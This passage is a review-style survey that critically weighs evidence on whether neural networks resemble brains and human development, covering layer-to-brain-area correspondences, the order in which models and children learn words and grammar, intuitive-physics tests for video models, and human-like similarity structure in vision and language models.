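The evidence for a shared order in time is weaker for vision. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compared convolutional networks with EEG recordings. The earliest layers matched best shortly after a picture appeared, as the claim predicts, but the deepest layers matched weakly throughout the 800 milliseconds that followed. The brain may have no late activity corresponding to the deepest layers, or EEG may be poor at detecting such activity.

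### Layers and brain regions

In vision, the claim that network layers correspond to brain areas has a longer record. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports that lower layers of image networks best predict responses in V1, intermediate layers in V2 to V4, and deep layers in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many researchers infer that the brain also builds up its representation of an object step by step.

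Newer data support a rougher version of this order. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used RSA to compare vision models with fMRI from eight people looking at photographs of scenes. The early visual areas matched the shallowest layers best, and a region on the side of the brain, involved in perceiving motion and social content, matched the deepest layers best. But a group of areas that process scene layout matched many layers about equally well.

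For language, the results conflict. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) found that early visual and auditory areas matched the lower layers of a model that processes video and language, while the inferior frontal gyrus and other language regions matched the deepest layers. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found no such progression in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. In most of the 416 brain regions, most pairs of layers predicted activity about equally well. Where one layer did predict activity best, the best layer often differed between languages.

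In that study, the model's representations changed steadily from layer to layer, so the encoding models seem to have relied on information that all the layers share, such as the meanings of single words. The correlations were also very low, averaging below 0.04 even in the large brain networks that the model predicted best, so a real difference between layers could easily go unnoticed.

### Driving a network with brain activity

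A brain region may carry the same information as a layer without having the same role in recognising objects. Sexton and Love (2022) therefore proposed a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. Suppose V4 corresponds to a middle layer of an image network. If the experimenter replaces that layer's activity with V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car, the network should output "car" without being given a picture.

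Sexton and Love fitted a linear mapping from brain activity to each layer of VGG-16, then used it to feed the network brain responses to new pictures. In two human fMRI datasets, every region along the visual pathway that recognises objects, including V1, worked best when connected to a later layer. The result was similar for V4 and IT in macaques. The pictures shown to the macaques did not fit the network's labels, so Sexton and Love measured how closely the network's output from brain activity resembled its output for the picture itself.

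A conventional analysis of the same macaque data gave the usual order, with early areas matching early layers. Sexton and Love explain the difference by distinguishing all the activity in a region from the part useful for the task. Most activity in an early area may follow simple features of the picture, while a smaller part carries information about what the object is.

One objection is that the recordings lack the detail an early layer needs. A few hundred measurements from V1 can hardly specify the millions of activations in the first layers of VGG-16, whereas a late layer needs little more than the object's category. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to support it. They also show that the network tends to remove noise added at early layers, and that the test can succeed at those layers when the input comes from an image instead of a brain.

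These replies show that the test isn't biased against early layers in principle, but the V1 recordings may still not have been detailed enough. The poor results at early layers are therefore weak evidence that V1 works differently from an early layer. The good results at late layers are more informative, because they show that V1 activity carries information about an object's category, or about something that varies with it, such as the background.

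### The same predictions without the same order

The match between layers and areas may also be partly due to the networks' design. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks on fMRI responses instead of labelled photographs. The responses came from V1, V2, V3 and V4 in eight people, who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. One network had a single sequence of layers for all four areas, and another had four separate branches, each trained on one area.

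The two networks predicted brain activity about equally well, but only the first had the familiar order. In that network, the lower half of the layers uniquely accounted for roughly 60% of the explained variance in V1 and 30% in V4. In the network with separate branches, the lower half uniquely accounted for about 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4. Predicting V4 did not require more processing steps than predicting V1.

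St-Yves and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "hierarchy" in the brain. Higher areas may need more steps of processing, depend on the results of lower areas, or take in a wider part of the image. Only the third pattern appeared in both networks. Deeper layers of a standard network also take in a wider part of the image, so a model with a single sequence of layers could place higher areas deeper whatever operations the brain uses.

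These results don't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Removing V1 would eliminate activity in V2 to V4, whereas deleting the V1 branch of the second network would leave its other branches unchanged. The second network therefore misrepresents how the areas depend on each other, even though it predicts their activity as well as the network with a hierarchy. The best models also left at least 22% of the explainable variance in an area unexplained, so better data might still distinguish the two networks.

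### Going back to earlier stages

The brain's visual system is recurrent. Later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so an early area can change its response after a later one has analysed the picture. A standard image network passes a picture through its layers once, from first to last. A language model takes each word it writes as new input, but it still processes each word in a single pass through its layers.

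Sexton and Love looked for signs of recurrence in the macaque recordings, in ten-millisecond steps. They used Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one signal help predict another signal's future. For overall firing, V4 predicted IT at first, as expected if signals travel forwards. For the activity that could drive the network to the right output, IT predicted V4 at first. Later, each area predicted the other in both analyses. These results suggest that information about the object's category arises in IT and then flows back to V4, although a third area that sends signals to both with different delays could produce the same pattern.

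If category information flows back, V4 has no fixed place in the order. It could resemble an early layer at first and a late layer shortly afterwards. fMRI is too slow to separate these two phases.

A network without recurrence could still go through the same steps as the brain. Three cycles through one brain area are equivalent to three successive layers with the same weights, so the layers would correspond to moments in time rather than places in the brain. This fits the results of Goldstein and colleagues, who found the order of the layers within single regions. They suggest that a model built from recurrent networks may be closer to the brain. But predicting brain activity may not show which kind of network is closer. St-Yves and colleagues cite work in which very deep networks without recurrence predicted brain signals as accurately as recurrent ones, even signals that the researchers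 could attribute to feedback.

Revising an interpretation is a clearer case. In "The old man the boats", most readers first take "man" as a noun and have to go back when the sentence stops making sense. A GPT-style model can't revise its state for "man" after reading "the boats", because each word's state depends only on that word and the ones before it. The model may still reach the right interpretation, but it has to build it in its states for later words.

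### What would establish a shared order?

To test for a shared order of operations, researchers need to predict what each stage contains. If a person and a model both use rounding to multiply 47 by 36, for example, 1,800 should appear before 1,692 in both. In the podcast study, they would have to predict that a brain region and a model layer both compute one particular feature of the current word before another, with the effects of neighbouring words removed. The shared order should also be stronger than with a model that has parallel branches or one that simply mixes neighbouring words.

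Comparing individual items would make the test stricter. If the network and the brain take the same steps, an item that needs an extra step should reach its final state at a deeper layer in the network and at a later time in the brain. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Lepori, 2025) reports a related test with 20 models in six domains. Measures of how processing changed from layer to layer improved predictions of human processing, compared with the final layer alone. Larger models were not always more human-like. These results suggest that depth in a network is related to effort in people, but an item can be hard for both because it is rare or ambiguous, without requiring the same extra step.

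Precisely timed recordings from several brain regions could test for recurrence by checking whether the same region matches different network layers at different moments. Finally, the steps must depend on each other in the same way. If a later step uses the result of an earlier one, disrupting the earlier step should also disrupt the later one in both systems. Removing V1 therefore distinguishes the brain from the network with separate branches, which comparing their prediction scores could not do.

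## Do networks learn in the same order as children, and pass the same tests?

Researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and check whether it acquires skills in the same order as children. They can also give a trained network the tests that psychologists designed for infants and children. Both comparisons can mislead. Networks and children may learn skills in the same order simply because any learner picks up common and easy things first. And a control that rules out a trivial explanation for a child's success on a test may not rule one out for a network's.

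### Grammar in 48 copies of GPT-2

*Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compares how children and models learn grammar. The team trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Every 100 training steps, the team ran 96 tests, most of them about grammar. Each test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

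The copies learned the skills in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between any two copies. The team's data on children came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to nearly six years, which recorded the types of sentence each child used at home. Only three of the 96 tests had a counterpart in that study: simple sentences, questions with words like "what", and relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang". The children learned these in that order, and so did 46 of the 48 copies.

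This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three items can be ordered in six ways, so a model would match the children's order by chance one time in six. Evanson, Lakretz and King raise 1/6 to the 46th power to get a tiny probability, but this treats the 46 models as independent. The models share a design and a training text, so their agreement mainly shows that this design learns this text in a reliable order. The match between that order and the children's is a single observation about three items.

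The models didn't really learn the last of the three skills either. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can get the verb right by looking at the nearest noun. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", this shortcut gives the wrong verb. On relative clauses where the shortcut fails, the models never did better than chance. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of such sentences right, so more data might solve the problem.

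The order also depends on how researchers define learning. For the comparison with children, Evanson, Lakretz and King counted a skill as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. They also measured how long a model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and by that measure agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills the models learned. They suspect that this second measure is unreliable for skills that the models never learn well.

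### First words

Vocabulary allows a comparison of hundreds of items instead of three. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) followed 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report what their children say. They trained four language models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT. They counted a word as learned when a model's predictions of it were halfway between chance and the best the model ever achieved. For children, they used the age at which half of them say the word.

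| | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by word frequency alone | 91–94% | About 1% |
| Word length | Longer words earlier | Shorter words earlier |
| Concrete words, such as "ball" | No significant effect | Earlier |
| Nouns compared with verbs | Later in the two left-to-right models | Earlier |
| Words that occur in long sentences | Later in three of the four models | Later |

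The 1% figure understates how much frequency matters to children, because they learn words like "the" late even though these words are very common. Once the analysis accounts for word class and the other features, frequency helps predict when children learn a word. But some effects also run in opposite directions in the models and in children, and the models' stronger dependence on frequency can't easily explain that.

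The models had read books and Wikipedia, whereas the word counts for children came from speech to children, so models trained on more child-like data might match children better. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that a model's learning order didn't help to predict when children learn words, once frequency, concreteness and word class were known. In a separate analysis of 20 children, models trained on a child's own language environment were slightly better than a comparison at picking out the words that the child could say, but word frequency alone did slightly better still.

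Children and language models can learn even "a" and "the", two of the most common words in English, in different orders. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) compared four children with Pythia-70m, a small language model with many copies saved during training. The children favoured "a" at first, while the model began with "the", which is about twice as common. The researchers suggest that "the" is harder for children because a speaker must know which particular object is meant. In an experiment they cite, 19-month-olds showed some grasp of this but 14-month-olds did not.

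The model's early preference is not quite comparable, though. When it produced only "the", it was looping phrases like "and the" and never used either article correctly. A better starting point for the comparison would be its first correct use of an article in a phrase. Frequency also doesn't explain why the model ended up using the two words about equally often.

Children's learning speeds up in a way that the models' does not. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to vocabulary reports for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In simplified form, it relates a child's odds of saying a given word to the child's age $t$:

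$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If every hour of speech counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. Frank estimated $\kappa$ for the children at between 10.6 and 13.3. At 11, the odds nearly triple over the same two months. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, the equivalent value was close to 1.

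Training on child-like text was therefore not enough to produce child-like vocabulary growth. Children's growth may accelerate because they use the words they know to work out new ones, which would mean they learn differently from the networks. It may also accelerate because their memory, hearing or pronunciation develops, and Frank notes that parents' reports can't distinguish a larger vocabulary from a greater ability to speak.

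### Which brain regions does a network match first?

The same approach works with brain recordings. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv3, a Meta vision network that learns from unlabeled photographs. At many points in its training, they used encoding models to predict the brain activity of people looking at pictures. For each brain region, they calculated a half-time, the point in training when the network reached half of its final score for that region.

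The half-times were short for early visual areas such as V1 and long for prefrontal areas at the front of the brain. Across regions, they correlated with distance from V1 (0.91). They were also longer in regions that grow more between infancy and adulthood (0.88), have a thicker cortex (0.77) or respond more slowly (0.71), and shorter in regions with more myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85). Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues suggest that the network's training may model part of how the brain develops.

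These five correlations are not fully independent, because the properties tend to change together from the back of the brain to the front. The recordings also all came from adults. V1 responds to edges and other simple patterns, which image networks usually learn first, and prefrontal areas respond to more abstract properties. The network could therefore match V1 first because edges are easier to learn, regardless of how an infant's brain develops.

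The team also trained versions of the network on satellite images and on microscope images of cells. Both became more similar to the brain during training, though less than a version trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. Comparing the half-times of these versions region by region would be useful. If a network trained only on cell images also matched V1 first and prefrontal areas last, the order would depend little on child-like experience.

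Brain recordings from children are rare. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from epilepsy patients aged 2 to 46, with over 7,400 electrodes in total, as they listened to *The Little Prince*. Features of speech sounds were already detectable in the youngest group, aged 2 to 5, and did not change significantly with age. Features of whole words, such as frequency and part of speech, were easier to detect in older groups.

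The team then compared the recordings with Llama 3.1 before and after its training on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). When they tried to read the model's representations out of brain activity, training improved the results more for the older groups than for the youngest. They say the trained model learned representations that can only be found in older brains, but "more easily found" would be safer, because training helped in every age group when they instead predicted brain activity from the model. When they tried to read the representations of a speech model, wav2vec 2.0, out of brain activity, they found no clear effect of age.

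The simple word features showed the same improvement with age as Llama's representations. Any model that represents words well would probably fit older brains better, however it learned to. The study also compared only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether Llama went through the same intermediate stages as children.

### Would any learner follow the same order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that language models from several families learn skills in a fairly stable order, even when their training data differ. The order may therefore come partly from the tasks, since a skill that combines two simpler ones is likely to be learned after them. But the study only covered language models, so it doesn't show whether a very different learner would follow the same order.

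The training data also matter. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models learned verb meanings before syntax with every type of training text, but the gap was largest with child-directed speech. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that language models learn in distinct stages, as some theories of child language predict, but notes that the order could simply reflect how often each construction occurs.

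If frequency alone would produce the observed order in nearly any learner, a match between children and networks is almost no evidence about mechanism. A useful test needs material in which frequency and complexity don't go together. Experimenters could invent a small language with short and long constructions, make some of each kind common and others rare, and teach it to children as a game and to networks from scratch. Learners will master a long, common construction before a short, rare one if frequency drives the order, and after it if complexity does.

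Even if children and networks agreed on that comparison, they might share only a sensitivity to frequency or complexity. To test for a shared mechanism, experimenters could remove a structure that may help learners acquire a later one. Suppose children learn relative clauses partly by building on what they know about questions. Children taught a version of the language without questions should then take longer to learn relative clauses, even if they hear just as many of them. If networks learn the same way, they should show the same delay.

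The experiment should also include a program that only counts short sequences of words. If it produced the same order and the same delays, the match between children and networks would not be evidence of anything more sophisticated than counting. Researchers could start with networks, where removing questions from the training text is easy, and run the experiment with children only for the constructions that produce a clear delay in networks.

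### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't explain what they know about objects, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant sees a possible event and a similar impossible one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that the infant expected the ball to continue to exist.

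Researchers measure surprise in a video network by its prediction error instead of looking time. The network predicts the next part of a video, and the error is the difference between its prediction and what follows. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to test V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of videos instead of their pixels. Given pairs of possible and impossible videos, V-JEPA had a higher error for the impossible one in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on a second test and 62% on a third. Guessing would give 50% on each. V-JEPA did well on objects that vanish or change shape but showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity or collisions.

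Several controls make the infant experiments convincing, and they don't all carry over:

- Infants usually see a number of ordinary trials first, so that the novelty of the set-up wears off. A network with fixed weights doesn't get bored, so this control rules out nothing. Comparing it with untrained networks is more useful. On IntPhys these scored about 51%, but they scored 58% on a test of whether objects need support, so visible differences between the videos gave away part of the answer there.
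- The two events are identical except for the violation, which rules out a preference for brighter or busier scenes. For a network, the violation itself can change how hard a video is to predict. If an object vanishes, the empty background that follows may be easier to predict than a moving object.
- Some tests use sets of four videos. A ball rolls straight on or changes course, either with or without a brick in its way. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it, so neither an infant nor a network can succeed by always finding the same outcome more surprising.

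IntPhys and its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), both use sets of four videos. The successor has realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The same networks did much worse on it than on IntPhys.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
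| People | | 96.4% |

These networks date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The scores do show that 98% on the simpler test was not evidence of a general grasp of how objects behave. However, the human score comes from people who rated the videos on a scale, not from infants. The table therefore doesn't show that V-JEPA has less knowledge of objects than a five-month-old, who might also fail with moving cameras and long gaps.

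A model can also pick out the impossible video for reasons unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, and compared the prediction error there with the error over the whole video. They tested an early training checkpoint of a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from young children's head cameras. The whole-video error correctly picked out the impossible video in 66 of 150 pairs. But in 19 of those 66, the error at the violation was no higher for the impossible video, so the correct answer came from elsewhere in the video. In another 24 pairs, only the error at the violation picked out the impossible video.

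The two scores agreed much more often by the end of training, but accuracy was still near chance. Psychologists have had the same problem with infants, because total looking time can hide a reaction to one part of a scene. Checking where the reaction occurs is a good control for both infants and networks, and it matters more for a network because its overall error includes every patch of the background.

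Training these networks on what children see may not be enough to teach them intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored only 52%. But 472 hours is only about seven weeks of a child's waking life, at ten hours a day, and the network couldn't reach for objects or feel them fall. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) adds that infants connect sounds with the events that cause them, while the usual tests of this kind are silent.

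### Shapes, geometry and matching

Young children tend to extend a new name by shape. If an experimenter calls a U-shaped wooden object "a dax" and asks for another dax, a child will usually pick another U-shaped object rather than another wooden one. Because the word and object are invented, neither a child nor a network can answer from memory. Experimenters also ask children to match the objects without naming them. If the preference for shape is stronger with a name, it reflects something about how children think names work. A network that only labels pictures has no second task for comparison, so a preference for shape can't support this conclusion. Many such networks may not even prefer shape. Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, cite evidence that convolutional networks rely strongly on local details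 of an image.

Upadhyay and colleagues used a geometry test in which people pick the odd one out of six figures. The other five share a property, such as symmetry about a slanted line. Psychologists had already given the test to the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, in isolated villages. The participants had little or no schooling, so their success could not have come from geometry lessons. Networks trained to label photographs aren't taught geometry either, but their training often includes altered copies of the same photograph, which teaches them to ignore some of the changes they need to notice in the test. This probably explains part of their poor performance on geometrical transformations.

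The best of five networks chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. Upadhyay and colleagues report human accuracies of 90.7% for the Mundurucu and 62.8% for Western children aged three to six, but these figures appear to be a mistake. They equal 39/43 and 27/43, and the paper reports that the two groups did better than chance on 39 and 27 of the 43 concepts. The Mundurucu also scored 84% on their best category, so their overall accuracy can't have been 90.7%. People probably did better than the networks, but the paper's figures don't show by how much.

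The paper also compares which categories were hard for people and for networks. The best network's scores correlated at 0.52 with the young children's, and another network's correlated at 0.81. With only seven categories, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and the study made 15 such comparisons. The pattern is worth testing with more figures in each category, but it is weak evidence that the same things are difficult for children and networks.

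In a much larger comparison, *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested macaques, US adults and children, Tsimane' people from Bolivia, and over 200 networks. In three matching tasks, participants saw a sample picture and chose the option that went with it, based on the meaning of pictures, the regularity of shapes or the relations between items. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices diverged further from those of adults. But RSA suggested that the networks shared internal structure with all the human groups.

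Li and colleagues take this as a sign of overlapping strategies, and propose that networks which fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. A less interesting possibility is that people and the networks both represent the shapes strongly, and this easy feature dominates the RSA score. A network could then score well but still choose the wrong option. For example, if the sample is two identical circles, the network could choose a circle beside a square, while someone who matches by relation would choose two identical squares.

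Monkeys and networks can also fail a task for different reasons, so a low score isn't enough to show that a network is at an earlier stage of human development. It should also make the particular mistakes that young children make, and with more training those mistakes should change as children's do. Monkeys and networks can use different shortcuts to pass, too. Researchers place the options at random so that a monkey or child can't score well by habitually choosing the left side. A network has no such habit if researchers compute its choice from distances between its activations, so they need to check for other shortcuts, such as choosing the option with the most matching pixels.

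### What would make the comparison fair?

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines often confuse competence (what a system knows or can do in principle) with performance (what it does in a particular test). For example, young infants don't reach for a toy hidden under a cloth, which once seemed to show that they didn't know it was still there. Tests of looking time later suggested that they did know, but couldn't yet act on it. A network might likewise fail a test because of how the test is designed, even if it has the competence.

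Some results for video networks support this view. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained different readouts to judge IntPhys 2 videos from a network's activations. For V-JEPA 2, the score was 41% with a linear readout and 78% with one that could combine information across time. Shuffling the frames lowered the higher score by 24 points, so that score depended partly on the order of events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) obtained 55% to 68% by reading out the activations of several video networks, including some that generate videos.

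These networks therefore carry more information about impossible events than their prediction errors show. But a trained readout has seen labelled examples of possible and impossible videos, so it may have learned part of the task. Infants look longer at a vanishing ball without such training. The readout's better performance shows that the information is available in the network, but not that the network uses it to form expectations.

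Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that a network may succeed only because of advantages people don't have. It may have far more training data, an easier version of the task, or a superhuman memory, like Centaur, which can recall 256 digits. Frank estimates that children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while Llama 3.1 learned from roughly 400,000 times as many tokens. Researchers can also make the test easier for the network. Garrido and colleagues, for example, chose the video length that gave V-JEPA its best score on each physical property, whereas an infant gets only one attempt.

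Both complaints can apply to the same study. In IntPhys 2, people watched ten videos of physically possible events before they began, and each answer was decided by a majority vote among three of them. Language models like Gemini didn't get this practice because they couldn't take in ten videos at once. But Bordes and colleagues ran most of the networks about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result in each column of their table. With people near 96% and the networks below 60%, neither advantage is likely to explain the whole gap, but both would matter if the scores were closer.

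Researchers can't make the conditions identical, because a network without a body will never have a child's experience. But they can decide before a test which limits count as performance limits, and predict what should happen when those limits are removed. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA misses collisions mainly because it receives too few frames per second. If so, it should detect impossible collisions in slowed-down videos, and if it still misses them, the frame rate was not the main reason.

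## Do networks have human concepts?

Someone who has the concept of a bird can do more than pick out birds. A network may share some of these abilities with people and lack others, so anyone who claims that networks have human concepts should specify which abilities they mean. At least four can come apart:

- Sorting examples correctly. The network labels penguins as birds and bats as something else. The evidence should include pictures that break the usual confounds, such as birds indoors and bats against a blue sky.
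- Judging similarity as people do. The network treats a robin as more like a sparrow than like a penguin. Here the evidence has to include comparisons between birds, because a system that only separates birds from everything else would get the other comparisons right.
- Using the concept in inference. Someone who hears that sparrows have a certain enzyme will expect it in robins sooner than in bats. The fact should be invented, so that neither a person nor a model can remember the answer.
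- Extending the concept to new cases, such as a bird folded from paper. The best cases are those where the concept and the likeliest shortcut give different answers.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested some of these abilities separately in Llama 3 70B, using similarity judgments, categories, and scales for particular features. The results of different tests must also agree with each other. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people's concepts had much the same structure whether the researchers estimated it from lists of features, ratings of pairs, or choices among three items. A language model's structure changed with the task. The structure in its choices among three items accounted for 80% of the variance in the structure estimated from people's choices, but the structure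 in its pair ratings accounted for only 14%. That model is now old, but the test is still useful because if the similarities measured in a system change with the form of the question, it is hard to tell which of them describe its concepts.

### The odd one out

Most large studies of similarity use the odd-one-out task. People see three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and choose the two most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

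The 4.7 million judgments that Mehta and Bonner used come from THINGS, the standard collection. Its 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Different people agree on a triplet only about two-thirds of the time, so a model that predicts single choices can score at most about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

To find the dimensions behind these choices, researchers give every object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. They adjust the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible. The similarity of objects $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of their weights, $s_{ab} = \sum_k a_k b_k$, and the probability that $c$ is the odd one out is

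$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}} + e^{s_{ac}} + e^{s_{bc}}}$$

Suppose one dimension has weights of 2 for tomato and 1 each for milk and wine, another has weights of 0 for tomato and 2 each for milk and wine, and table has a weight of 0 on both. Among tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs 0, so table is the odd one out with a probability of 0.79. Among tomato, milk and wine, milk and wine have a similarity of 5 and the other two pairs 2, so tomato is the odd one out with a probability of 0.91. The method produces dimensions without labels. Researchers name them afterwards, here as food and drink, by looking at the objects with the largest weights.

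In 2023, *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared many vision models with human similarity judgments. A model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but not royal or sports-related objects. The result about size may apply only to models of that time. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, cite evidence that large models with diverse training data typically match people better.

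A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used the same method to derive dimensions from people and from a vision network, and found that people relied mostly on meaning and the network mostly on appearance. Given a cherry, a tomato and a bus, a person might leave out the bus because it isn't food, and a network because it isn't round. Their answers would match, so the network's answer would be scored as correct. The difference would show only in a triplet where the two reasons lead to different choices, such as a cherry, a banana and a red ball.

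### Sixty-six dimensions from a chatbot

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 4.7 million human triplets. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures of the objects, while GPT-3.5, which can't take images, received their names and short definitions. The researchers then derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices. Most were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

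| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Dimensions needed to explain nearly all of its predictable choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions to match the number already known for people, so the equal number isn't a finding. They counted two dimensions as a match if their correlation was above 0.4, which means the dimensions share more than 16% of their variance. That is far above chance with 1,854 objects, but it is a loose standard for calling two dimensions the same. The dictionary definitions given to GPT-3.5 also helped it with the categories, since a definition usually states what kind of thing an object is.

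People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had, even though Gemini saw the pictures. The models had separate dimensions for categories such as vegetables and headwear, which people seem to include in broader groups. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across about 4,400 words. Models trained only on language matched human ratings of features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not of sensory and motor features, and models with visual training did better.

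Du and colleagues call the 66 dimensions "mental representations", but they derived them from the models' answers. For a vision-language model whose internal states they could read, similarities based on its answers correlated at only 0.38 with similarities based on its image features. The answers also matched human judgments much better than the features did (0.70 against 0.42). For Llama 3.1, the two methods matched human judgments about equally well. The dimensions are therefore good evidence that the models judge similarity somewhat as people do, but weaker evidence about the internal states that produce those judgments.

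### What vision models lacked

Three random objects from THINGS usually belong to different broad groups, so the task rarely tests finer distinctions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore collected new judgments from 473 people at three levels of abstraction (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Some triplets showed three very different things, some showed three things of the same kind, and some showed two of one kind and one of another.

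Vision models did well on the last type but often badly on broad comparisons, where one model scored 36%, barely above guessing. The models grouped similar dog breeds together but did not systematically represent the relation between a dog and a fish, which are both animals but look different. One model put lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

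To correct this, the team first fitted a linear mapping from one large vision model's features to the THINGS judgments. The resulting "teacher" predicted 61.7% of human choices. They grouped ImageNet photographs by the teacher's features and formed triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible answer for every triplet. The team then trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities, penalizing large changes from their original weights.

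| Comparison | Before | After | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of a kind and one other | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained models could exceed the human figure because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and a single person often disagrees with the majority. On broad comparisons, retraining also raised the correlation between the models' uncertainty and human response times from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has learned from language as well as images, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

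Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. When the models had to learn each category from one labelled picture, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks usually misclassify them.

### Does it count if someone has to train it in?

The scores before retraining are strong evidence against the claim that learning to label or describe photographs is enough to produce human similarity structure. But the teacher needed only a linear remapping of its existing features, fitted to human judgments about 1,854 objects, and the students also improved on new pictures and other similarity tasks. The original model evidently had much of the necessary information but weighted it differently from people.

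The usual training objective may explain the missing structure. A network trained to distinguish 1,000 categories gains little by placing lizards near fish. Mehta and Bonner's networks, which learned only eight broad classes, matched the THINGS judgments well without being trained on them. The structure can therefore arise without training on human similarity judgments, although the classes came from people or from a network trained on captions.

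Demircan and colleagues trained a network on thousands of short tasks. In each task, the network saw a sequence of pictures and answers and had to discover a hidden rule, such as whether a picture showed a small animal. They kept only the linear mapping the network had learned to apply to each picture's features. For all four image models they tried, the remapped features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original features did. They also better predicted how people learned a hidden category, such as kitchen-related objects, from feedback. In a second learning task, which used rewards, remapping improved predictions for only two of the four models.

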